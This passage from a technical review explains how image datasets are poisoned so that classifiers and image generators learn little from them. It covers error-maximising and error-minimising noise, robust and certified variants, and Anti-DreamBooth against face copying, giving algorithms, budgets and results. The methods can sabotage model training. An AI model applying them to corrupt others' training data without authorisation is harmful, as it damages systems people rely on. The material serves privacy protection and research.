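Random noise with a budget of 8/255 left a ResNet-18 with 90.52% accuracy, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the damage. DeepConfuse reduced accuracy to 31.10%, and a version of gradient matching adapted to availability poisoning reduced it to 53.67%. The most effective earlier method was error-minimising noise, which reduced it to 19.85%. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed this noise, which lowers the loss on each training image instead of raising it.

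On ImageNet, the choice of objective mattered much more. A ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean data, 36.63% when trained on untargeted poisons at 8/255, and 1.45% when trained on class-targeted ones. At 4/255, class-targeted poisons still reduced accuracy to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images towards a fairly small number of the 1,000 classes. If pictures from 50 classes all acquire features of the same dog breed, those features can't help a network tell the 50 labels apart, so it is less likely to learn to use them. A class-targeted attack gives each label its own set of misplaced features.

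The untargeted attack is also less reliable, because its strength varies with the random start. Fowl and colleagues reported results for one of their better poisoned datasets, so a single attempt should be expected to give weaker results than the published ones. A company with the clean data could likewise make several versions and pick the best.

Fowl and colleagues also tested face recognition on WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people. They perturbed the pictures of 50 people at 8/255 and left the rest clean. A network trained on the mixture recognised clean pictures of the 50 people 8% of the time, compared with 86% without protection and 16% with error-minimising noise. The comparison with error-minimising noise favours the error-maximising poisons, because Fowl and colleagues used a surrogate already trained on WebFace, whereas Huang and colleagues made their noise with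 pictures of 100 people from another collection.

### Attack strength and the choice of surrogate

A weak evasion attack can fool an ordinary network, but it makes a poor poison. With a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, the number of steps had a large effect:

| Attack used to make the poisons | Victim's clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 76.35% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
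| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |

The loss matters too. Poisons made with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is often better than cross-entropy for evasion, left a ResNet-18 with 48.40% accuracy and a GoogLeNet with 19.25%. The random image changes during the attack mattered much less. In a variant that used the sign of Adam's step, omitting these changes raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 6.17% to 6.96%.

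Other ordinarily trained surrogates also produced strong poisons for a ResNet-18, whose accuracy was 9.71% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 12.42% with a MobileNetV2 and 18.53% with a VGG19. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 surrogate, the victim's accuracy was 81.79%. Turner and colleagues had used adversarially trained surrogates for backdoors, but they only needed to make a picture hard to recognise without its trigger. The adversarially trained surrogate's failure here suggests that availability poisons depend on features that such a network mostly ignores.

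### Features of the wrong class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) had already described such features. In a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f assigns a number to each image. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

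Suppose dogs have the label +1 and cats −1, and each image has just two values, a shape s and a texture u. A clean dog is (1, 0.1) and a clean cat is (−1, −0.1). An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the sign of the texture but not of the shape, so the texture is a non-robust feature.

A surrogate with the score s + 20u gives the clean dog 3 and the clean cat −3. PGD lowers both values of the dog by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.1), which scores −1.2, so the surrogate now predicts "cat". It raises both values of the cat by 0.2, to (−0.8, 0.1). A victim that trains on these images with their true labels can fit them with the score s − 20u, which gives the poisoned dog 2.8 and the poisoned cat −2.8. That score gives the clean dog −1 and the clean cat 1, so the victim misclassifies both.

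The victim could also fit the poisoned images using s alone, and it would then classify clean images correctly. The poison works only if the victim learns to rely heavily on texture. Experiments by Fowl and colleagues indicate that deep networks do something similar.

Their ResNet-18 victim classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, so the poison did not stop it from learning. It scored only 6.16% on the clean versions, about the same as on clean test images, although it had trained on nearly identical pictures. Random guessing would score about 10%, and a lower score suggests that the network learned associations that lead it to the wrong class.

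The victim's errors followed the pattern of the attack. The class-targeted attack made the surrogate classify perturbed aeroplanes as cats. The victim, which was trained on those images with the label "aeroplane", then classified clean cats as aeroplanes.

Fowl and colleagues also replaced the true labels of the perturbed images with the surrogate's predictions. A new ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled poisons reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, or 75.69% when the labels were the surrogate's full probabilities instead of its top prediction. Relabelling is no use as a defence because the victim would need the poisoner's surrogate, which requires clean data to train.

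A network's labels reveal something about its decision boundaries whatever images it labels, which could also explain why relabelling worked. To check this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on them. The new network reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the surrogate's labels convey some information by themselves, but most of the recovered accuracy must come from the perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

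In another test, they removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled class-targeted set. The new network still recognised clean cats, although the only training images labelled "cat" were perturbed aeroplanes. It could not recognise clean frogs, because the perturbed cats had been the only images labelled "frog". Instead, it tended to call the frogs trucks, the label it had seen on perturbed frogs. Networks can evidently learn from the visible content as well as from the perturbation.

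### Evidence from other experiments

Two years earlier, Ilyas and colleagues had made nearly the same kind of data but chosen the opposite labels. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image towards another class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the network still reached 63.3% accuracy on clean test images when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when every image of a class got the same target. The second task is harder because the visible content consistently predicts the wrong label.

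In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy. They then made perturbations that fooled one network but left a group of similar networks predicting the original class. Training on these images with their target labels gave 11.3% accuracy for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit a quirk of one set of weights and contain almost nothing that another network can learn.

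Such examples would presumably make poor poisons, although Crawford and colleagues didn't test them with the true labels. Ordinary PGD seldom produces them at the usual budget. Crawford and colleagues compared the outputs of other networks before and after each successful attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 3/255, 39.6% of the perturbations changed those outputs by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. This is consistent with Fowl and colleagues' finding that perturbations did much more damage at 8/255 than at 4/255.

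The same measurements help explain why adversarially trained surrogates do so badly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a targeted attack on an adversarially trained network failed on 61.6% of test images, and 36.6% of the successful perturbations had little effect on similar networks. Most images in a training set perturbed this way would therefore acquire few usable features of another class.

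It is less clear why the victim relies on the perturbation when the visible content also predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues note that ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it. This explains why a network might use the perturbation, but not why it largely ignores the picture. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues trained networks on 25 kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 data. The networks whose training loss fell fastest tended to have the lowest peak accuracy on clean images. The perturbation may therefore do the most damage when it is easier to learn than the picture.

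A network trained on poisoned data can still learn from the visible content early in training. With a copy of Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, clean accuracy peaked at 57.30% around the eighth epoch, then ended at 8.15%. Someone who kept the best early version of the network would lose much less accuracy than the final figure suggests.

### Why adversarial training has the opposite effect

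Adversarial training also uses PGD images with their true labels, but it lowers clean accuracy only moderately. The difference is that a poisoner computes the perturbations once, against a surrogate, while adversarial training keeps updating them against the model being trained.

In the two-value example, the poisoned dog always has a texture of −0.1, so a negative texture reliably indicates a dog. Suppose the victim learns the score s − 20u and then switches to adversarial training. PGD against this score raises the dog's texture, because that now lowers the score. If the network then reversed its weight on texture, the next attack would lower the texture again. The network can't rely on texture for long in either direction, while the shape keeps predicting the label. For the same reason, adversarial training on the poisoned images restores much of the lost accuracy.

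### The conflicting result with 20 steps

Five months before Fowl and colleagues published, Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximising noise and concluded that it did not stop a network from learning if the noise was computed separately for each image. They perturbed all of CIFAR-10 using 20 steps of PGD on a pre-trained ResNet-18, with the same budget of 8/255.

A single error-maximising pattern shared by all the images in a class did work. The network's clean accuracy never rose above about 50% and was much lower late in training. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a shared pattern is directly linked to a label, while separate perturbations have no explicit link to it. Fowl and colleagues' results show that separate perturbations can work too. Their pixel patterns differ, but in a class-targeted attack all the perturbed aeroplanes, for example, carry features of cats, which links the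 perturbations to the aeroplane label closely enough for the attack to work.

Fowl and colleagues ran the attack for 250 steps, while Huang and colleagues used 20. Fowl and colleagues also applied random image changes during the attack and reported results for one of their better untargeted datasets. They trained victim models for 100 epochs and reduced the learning rate three times, whereas Huang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and lowered the rate gradually from 0.025.

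The number of steps is the most likely cause. Fowl and colleagues' own poisons did far more damage with more steps, so a 20-step attack could plausibly be much weaker than theirs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took up the discrepancy directly, using Fowl and colleagues' code to make class-targeted poisons with different numbers of steps:

| PGD steps | Surrogate | Poisons that fool other networks (average) | Victim's peak clean accuracy | Victim's final clean accuracy |
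|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| 100 | ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| 250 | ResNet-18 | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 with the same surrogate lowered final accuracy by 50 points. With 10 steps, the victim's peak accuracy was high enough that a developer might have had little reason to suspect poisoning. Huang and colleagues found much the same with 20 steps. The change from 100 to 250 steps is harder to interpret because the surrogate also changed.

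Some of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' other poisons show that more attack steps don't always make a stronger poison. A ten-step attack with momentum on a ResNet-18 surrogate reduced the victim's final accuracy to 25.27%. A 100-step attack that combined recolouring, small distortions of shape and ordinary pixel changes fooled other networks 91.13% of the time, but a victim trained on its images still had a final accuracy of 80.00%. The researchers concluded that a stronger or more transferable evasion attack does not necessarily make a better poison. One possible reason is that recolouring can hide an image's own class without consistently adding the features of another, but they did not test this.

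Their experiments make it likely that 20 steps were too few. But they did not repeat the 20-step attack with Huang and colleagues' training schedule and then change only the number of steps, so part of the disagreement could still come from the victim model's training or from details of the attack.

### Other error-maximising methods

*Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) kept the class-targeted idea but replaced the single surrogate with 15 versions of one network, saved every eight epochs during training. The input gradients of these versions were nearly perpendicular to one another, about as different as those of separate architectures. The poisoner therefore gets the benefit of many surrogates by training only one network.

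The attack also changes the loss, moving each image's internal features towards the average features of a wrong class, as computed by each saved version, instead of aiming at a wrong label. It takes 30 steps of 30 backward passes each, or about 900 passes per image. The main gain is that much fainter changes can now severely reduce accuracy. At a budget of 2/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images scored 14.68%, compared with 41.35% for the best earlier method given the same total computation. At 8/255, accuracy was below 5.7%, but Fowl and colleagues' 6.25% had already left little room for improvement.

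The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) goes back to the two-level problem and replaces the victim with a mathematical approximation. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) explain the method in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its training comes to follow a formula based on the neural tangent kernel,

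K(x, x′) = E[ ∇θ f(x; θ) · ∇θ f(x′; θ) ]

where f is the network's output and E averages over random starting weights. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on x′ would change the output for x. With it, the poisoner can calculate what the approximate network would predict after any chosen amount of training, then use projected gradient ascent on the training images to raise its loss on clean validation images. NTGA thus aims at the harm the poisoner wants, but for an idealised network instead of a real one.

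Hapuarachchi and Xiong judge NTGA competitive with the error-maximising attack of Fowl and colleagues, but weaker than error-minimising noise and DeepConfuse. This is hard to reconcile with Fowl and colleagues' comparison, in which their attack clearly beat both. Rankings of poisons seem to depend a good deal on how each study generates the poisons and trains the victim models.

The names of these methods can also be misleading. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to keep models from learning or retaining data, defines error-maximising perturbations through an optimisation problem in which the surrogate keeps training on the perturbed images, whereas Fowl and colleagues use a fixed surrogate. The survey counts attacks that lower the loss on a wrong label as error-maximising, yet it lists Self-Ensemble Protection, which steers images towards a wrong class, among the error-minimising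 methods.

Zhang and colleagues also describe extensions to other kinds of training. One, AAP, targets contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same image. Another, GUE, sets up a game between a classifier and a generator that produces perturbations to maximise the classifier's error.

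## Perturbations that leave a model little to learn

After their 20-step error-maximising noise failed to stop a network from learning, Huang and colleagues instead changed each training image so that a network would classify it with almost no error. They called these images unlearnable examples, reasoning that a network learns by correcting its errors and so should learn nothing from an image that causes none.

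### Alternating two minimisations

The objective contains two minimisations, one inside the other:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ minimum over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

where every δᵢ stays within the budget. Adversarial training has a maximum in place of the inner minimum. Here the weights and the perturbations both lower the same loss. The inner problem needs only a change of sign in the PGD update:

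xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues alternate the two as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-18 surrogate for ten steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Hold its weights fixed and run 20 PGD steps of size ε/10 on every training image, lowering the loss and projecting back into the budget.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise go back to step 1.

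The surrogate starts from random weights, and Huang and colleagues keep each burst of training short. They don't explain this choice in detail, but a plausible reason is that a fully trained surrogate already classifies the images by their visible content, so PGD would mostly exaggerate real features of the class, which also help a model classify clean images. A barely trained surrogate has learned few real features, so PGD can lower its loss fastest by adding whatever pattern suits its current weights. The next burst of training makes the surrogate respond more strongly to that pattern, and the next round of PGD strengthens the pattern again.

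### One pattern per image or one per class

Huang and colleagues also made a version of the procedure above in which all images of a class share one perturbation instead of each having its own. They updated the shared perturbation by one PGD step for each image in turn and stopped when the error rate fell below 10%. They computed these perturbations from a fifth of the training images, then added them to the whole training set. This took about 10% of the time needed to train a network normally, compared with 60% for per-image perturbations.

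The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on the unprotected training set and after training on the fully protected one. The perturbation budget was 8/255, or 16/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Per-image noise | Per-class noise |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
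| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

Per-class noise did more damage than per-image noise on three of the four datasets, and by a wide margin on the two with 100 classes. The noise also worked on other network architectures. On CIFAR-10 with per-image noise, a VGG-11 reached 29.00% accuracy and a DenseNet-121 reached 20.25%.

Per-class noise is easier to expose, though. A scraper who finds the original of one protected picture can subtract it from the protected version to get the noise, then remove that noise from the rest of the class.

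Someone with only a few pictures can use noise computed on another dataset. Huang and colleagues computed per-class patterns on ImageNet and added them to the most similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as the zebra pattern to horses and the hummingbird pattern to birds. Three kinds of network trained on these images ended at around 10% accuracy, though they learned some useful features in the first epoch. The pattern doesn't need to cover the whole picture. When each CIFAR-10 image had a 16 by 16 pixel patch at a random position, accuracy was 19.19%, compared with 87.23% for an 8 by 8 patch.

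### Protecting faces

In Huang and colleagues' WebFace test, the network recognised the 50 protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

Face verification still worked on the same 50 people, though somewhat less well than on the others. A verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the features a network computes for each, so it doesn't need to have learned that person's name. The features came from a network trained mostly on clean faces, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 2,600 people were enough to train a good feature extractor.

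Verification failed only when the entire training set was protected. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random non-matching pair, then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is guessing. A few people therefore can't expect to defeat a verification system by protecting their own photographs, because other people's photographs are enough to build it.

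### Whether there is really nothing to learn

The "nothing to learn" explanation has some support in how cross-entropy loss behaves. Its gradient is close to zero for an image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently, so training on that image barely changes the weights.

The protector made the loss small for the surrogate at the surrogate's final weights. A new network starts from different random weights and gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, whether or not the images carry noise. Its loss starts near 2.3, so it has plenty to learn. The loss is low later because of something the network learned earlier in training.

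Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argue that a model trained on perturbed images learns the noise. They gave each perturbation its image's label and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The classifier trained on per-image error-minimising noise reached 100% training accuracy, while one trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached only 49.9%. Fitting 50,000 examples perfectly from 3,072 values each would be practically impossible if the noise had no connection to the labels.

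Per-image noise is therefore linked to the labels, contrary to what Huang and colleagues thought. It can act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is absent from clean test images. Grass is a natural shortcut that a network may use to recognise cows.

Error-maximising poisons passed the same test, scoring 91.5% in the untargeted version and 100% in the class-targeted one. Replacing the surrogate's ReLU activations with smooth ones hardly changed the results.

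Separable noise could still be a side effect, so it matters whether trained networks use it. In an earlier test, run for another purpose, Huang and colleagues added one class's pattern to clean test images of other classes and counted how often the network predicted the pattern's class. When at least 80% of the training images had carried error-minimising patterns, it did so about three-quarters of the time or more.

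Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, ran a similar test on per-image noise. They added the noise of a randomly chosen training image to each clean test image and checked whether the network predicted that training image's label. It did so for 96.36% of images with their own method and 88.49% with NTGA, the attack based on the neural tangent kernel. The figure was only 17.97% for a robust variant of error-minimising noise, although that noise also ruins clean accuracy. In that case the network seems not to predict the label from the noise alone, so the shortcut explanation is incomplete.

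### Counter-examples to the linear explanation

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that noise can protect images without being linearly separable. The noise comes from *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), which uses fixed rules to generate each new value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of this noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images in the same study. A ResNet-18 trained on the protected images still reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean ones.

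Such noise can be simple without being linearly separable. Suppose the noise on a row of four pixels starts at 1 or −1 and follows one of two rules. In class A, each value is the negative of the previous one, so the noise is (1, −1, 1, −1) or (−1, 1, −1, 1). In class B, each value repeats the previous one, so the noise is (1, 1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1, −1). The two patterns in each class average to zero, so no weighted sum can put both of A's patterns on one side of a threshold and both of B's on the other. But a filter that adds neighbouring values outputs only zeros for A's patterns and only nonzero values for B's. Convolutional networks are built from filters of this kind, and a two-layer convolutional network can separate the real autoregressive noise.

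Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore suggest that effective noise has to be simple for a network to learn, and that linear separability is the kind of simplicity that optimisation finds most easily.

They also checked whether networks learn only the noise. They kept all but the last layer of a network trained on protected data, and retrained the last layer on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned nothing useful, the result should be no better than with random weights in those layers, which gave 35.97%. These are the best results from any point in training:

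| Noise in the training data | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| Error-minimising, per class | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising, per image | 39.56% |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 69.99% |

Networks trained on error-minimising noise learned almost nothing useful about the images, so "unlearnable" describes this data fairly well. The network trained on error-maximising poison learned a great deal but associated it with the wrong labels. Accuracy on clean images is below 25% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Error-minimising noise is the better choice for keeping information out of a model, and not merely spoiling its predictions.

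Liu and colleagues propose instead that the noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear one. As evidence, they show that networks trained partly on protected images lose more accuracy under FGSM, which works best on linear functions. With noise on half the training set, a one-step attack at 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained only on clean images. All eight kinds of noise they tried increased the loss of accuracy. But the shortcut explanation predicts the same result, because a network that has learned to classify images by faint noise will be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it is close to linear.

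### Patterns made without gradients

If the shortcut explanation is right, PGD shouldn't be necessary. Yu and colleagues tested this by making noise from random numbers. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and, for every image in the class, drew a random point near that corner. They stretched each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, scaled the pattern down and added it to the image. The method uses no surrogate, and the noise doesn't depend on the content of the images.

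A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise scored 13.54%, lower than with per-image error-minimising noise. Without the patches, the random crops and flips of ordinary training made the noise ineffective. On WebFace, the noise reduced recognition of 50 protected people to 13.6%. Yu and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ∞ norm, to the equivalent of about 6/255 per value, so the budgets aren't quite the same.

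Even random noise works if all the images of a class share it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 10.03% clean accuracy with one random pattern per class, which is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues had found the same effect but considered random patterns only partly effective, because a trainer could stop around the 15th epoch, before the network learned to depend on them. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training.

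Liu and colleagues kept PGD but reduced the surrogate to a linear classifier. Their loss has two parts. One rewards noise from which the classifier can predict the label, and the other rewards protected images on which the classifier is equally unsure about every class. They compared the result with other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same training procedure for every ResNet-18:

| Noise | Time to make it | Clean accuracy |
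|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 1,650 s | 24.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 54,460 s | 23.24% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 40,140 s | 19.11% |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 26,780 s | 8.94% |
| Linear surrogate | 41 s | 12.87% |
| Random patches (Yu and colleagues) | 2.5 s | 23.92% |
| Autoregressive | 15,230 s | 17.57% |

The random patches are less effective here than in Yu and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues gave them a smaller budget, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also measured a weaker effect, 25.75%, at the original size. The autoregressive noise took over four hours to generate, although its developers say it takes little computation because it needs no optimisation.

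PGD is therefore one way to find a pattern that networks learn easily, but for that purpose alone it has little advantage over random patches. The surrogate doesn't need to resemble the victim model, since a linear classifier works well. A gradient is more useful when the noise has to meet another condition, such as remaining effective under a particular kind of training.

### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

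Adversarial training largely defeats error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues found that it restored accuracy to about 85% on protected CIFAR-10, and to 79% even when they tripled the noise to 24/255. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) explains that the noise lowers the loss at the protected image, but adversarial training moves the image to a nearby point where the loss is high again.

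They added a third level to the objective, so that the loss stays low even after such a move:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ min over δᵘ of max over δᵃ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵘ + δᵃ, yᵢ) ]

The protector chooses δᵘ within a budget of ρᵘ, while δᵃ simulates the perturbation an adversarial trainer would add, within a budget of ρᵃ. For each step on δᵘ, the protector applies several random crops and flips to the protected image and runs PGD on each result to find the δᵃ that raises the loss most. With these δᵃ fixed, the protector averages the loss gradients with respect to δᵘ and takes one step that lowers the loss. After a set number of steps, the surrogate trains on the perturbed images. Without the crops and flips, ordinary data augmentation easily removed the protection. This noise took 15 hours to make in Liu and colleagues' comparison because the method runs PGD inside PGD.

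The noise needs a larger budget than the adversarial trainer has. If ρᵘ is no larger than ρᵃ, the trainer can choose δᵃ = −δᵘ and recover the clean image, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss. Noise of 8/255 is therefore not designed to withstand adversarial training at 8/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this combination with three PGD steps per image, and the network reached 87.07% accuracy when trained on the robust noise, compared with 87.16% when trained the same way on clean data. Fu and colleagues' evidence for their method is experimental, and they give no guarantee about networks that other people train.

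Starting from a pretrained network can also weaken these perturbations. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, compared training a ResNet-18 from scratch with training it from pretrained weights while keeping the first two blocks fixed. With pretrained weights, clean accuracy rose from 18.47% to 64.93% for error-minimising noise, from 17.25% to 45.76% for robust error-minimising noise, and from 13.91% to 79.27% for autoregressive noise. They think the early layers, having learned from natural images, filter out patterns that don't resemble natural features.

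Computing the noise on the same pretrained weights helped, but the benefit transferred poorly to networks with different weights. Their own method uses a pretrained reference network to make the noise resemble real image features in the early layers. They report that it beats earlier methods even when those layers are fixed, though the evidence is again only experimental.

### What the provable versions guarantee

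A test on a few networks can't rule out that some other network would learn more from the protected data. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, try to put an upper limit on clean accuracy. They train a surrogate on the protected images, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its weights many times, and record each noisy network's accuracy on clean test images. They then choose a probability q and a distance η, and calculate

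q̄ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The certified limit is the accuracy that a share q̄ of the noisy networks do not exceed, plus a small margin for sampling error. With q = 0.9 and η = σ, for example, q̄ is about 0.989. If 989 of 1,000 noisy networks score 25% or less, the limit is a little above 25%.

The theorem covers networks whose weights are drawn from a Gaussian with the same σ, centred within η of the surrogate's weights. With probability at least q, the clean accuracy of such a network is no higher than the limit. The theorem doesn't cover every network that someone might train on the data, because an independent training run need not end near the surrogate's weights, and the distance is undefined for a network with a different architecture. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection in their 2026 survey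 and add that the certified limit may be well below the accuracy that a trainer could achieve.

Wang and colleagues took a network trained on error-minimising noise and fine-tuned it on 5–10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, allowing only a small total change in its weights. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%, so a much more accurate network lay close to the original. They also present the certified limit as a bound on this kind of recovery, but the theorem is about randomly drawn weights, while fine-tuning searches for good ones. That search could find accurate networks even if they are extremely rare among random draws.

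The certified limit can be lowered by randomly disturbing the surrogate's weights while computing error-minimising noise, so that the noise suits networks with similar weights. On ImageNet, the limit was at most 18.9% lower than with earlier noise.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, perturb images to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, even the best classifier is wrong about 30% of them. They estimate this error from a sample by predicting each image's label from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to images with similar features. Projected gradient ascent then changes the images within the perturbation budget to increase the estimate, which rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453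 on CIFAR-10.

They prove that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed sample does not fall below its starting value. The proof assumes a smooth objective, but the estimate takes a maximum over classes and uses image features from a ResNet-18 with ReLU activations, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to their experiments. More seriously, the theorem concerns the perturbed images, while the protector cares about accuracy on clean ones. Error-minimising noise, for example, should lower the Bayes error of the training images because it makes them easier to tell apart, yet it still ruins clean accuracy.

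A ResNet-18 trained only on the protected images scored 28.12%, so the noise did less damage than ordinary error-minimising noise. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%. The method's main attraction is its effect when half the images are protected. Accuracy was then 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for a network trained on the clean half alone, which suggests that the protected images interfered with what the network learned from the clean ones.

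## Protecting pictures against image generators

Someone protecting a picture against a text-to-image model wants to stop the model from drawing a particular face or copying an artist's style. They can still use gradient steps under a limit on visible change, but they need a different loss from the one used against a model that predicts labels. Anti-DreamBooth, Glaze and Nightshade each use a different loss, and only Anti-DreamBooth uses plain PGD.

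### How a generator learns a new face or style

Stable Diffusion, an open model that all three tools target, is a diffusion model. Training mixes random noise into a picture and teaches a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture, its caption and the noise level. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1, and the mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, its squared error on that pixel is 0.01. The denoising loss is the average of these errors. To draw a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, a list of features that an encoder computes and a decoder turns back into pixels.

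Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a few new pictures. DreamBooth, a popular method, captions photographs of one person "a photo of sks person", so that the meaningless word "sks" comes to stand for that person. In *Anti-DreamBooth*, Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on four photographs in 15 minutes. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that copying an artist's style can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

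### Raising the denoising loss

A diffusion model draws through a long series of random steps, so a protector can't practically back-propagate from a finished fake to the photograph behind it. Le and colleagues attack the training loss instead. They solve

maximise over δ: the average of ‖n − n̂(x + δ, n, t)‖²

where n is the random noise, t is the noise level, and n̂ is the network's prediction after that noise has been mixed into the perturbed photograph. They run ordinary PGD, with a randomly chosen noise level at each step. The default budget is 0.05 with steps of 0.005.

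Choosing the perturbation is a two-level optimization problem because the forger will fine-tune a model on the perturbed photographs. One version of Anti-DreamBooth ignores this and uses a fixed surrogate model, fine-tuned on clean photographs of the person. The other version alternates between fine-tuning the surrogate and updating the perturbation.

1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on clean photographs.
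2. Run PGD on the photographs that need protection, raising the copy's denoising loss.
3. Fine-tune the original surrogate on the perturbed photographs, then return to step 1.

Le and colleagues tested both on 50 people from each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four photographs per person and generated 30 pictures for each prompt. They measured how often a face detector found no face in these pictures. When it did find one, a recognition network scored the face's similarity to real photographs of the person.

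With the alternating method, the share of pictures without a detectable face rose from 7% to 63% on VGGFace2, and the similarity score fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the share rose from 10% to 31% and the score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The fixed surrogate did slightly better there, so the extra work of alternating doesn't always improve protection. For VGGFace2, forty participants also counted how many of six generated pictures were of good quality and how many showed the right person. Protection reduced the first count from 4.72 to 0.42 on average, and the second from 3.70 to 1.16.

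Le and colleagues also tried pulling every photograph towards one chosen target. This hardly worked, although class-targeted poisons had been more reliable against classifiers.

Clean photographs quickly weaken the protection. The table gives the VGGFace2 results when the forger has four photographs in total:

| Protected photographs | Pictures with no detectable face | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
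| 4 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 7% | 0.63 |

Ordinary image processing undid most of the effect on identity. In the worst case for the protected person, the detector again failed on only 7% of pictures, and the similarity score rose to 0.59. Le and colleagues still call their method reasonably robust, because the generated pictures continued to score poorly on an automatic measure of quality. The processing itself may have caused part of those poor scores, and Le and colleagues give no results for unprotected photographs processed the same way.

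Later methods use the same kind of objective. A 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists several, including MetaCloak, which also raises the denoising error, and EUDP, which concentrates on the noise levels that matter most.

### Moving a picture towards another style

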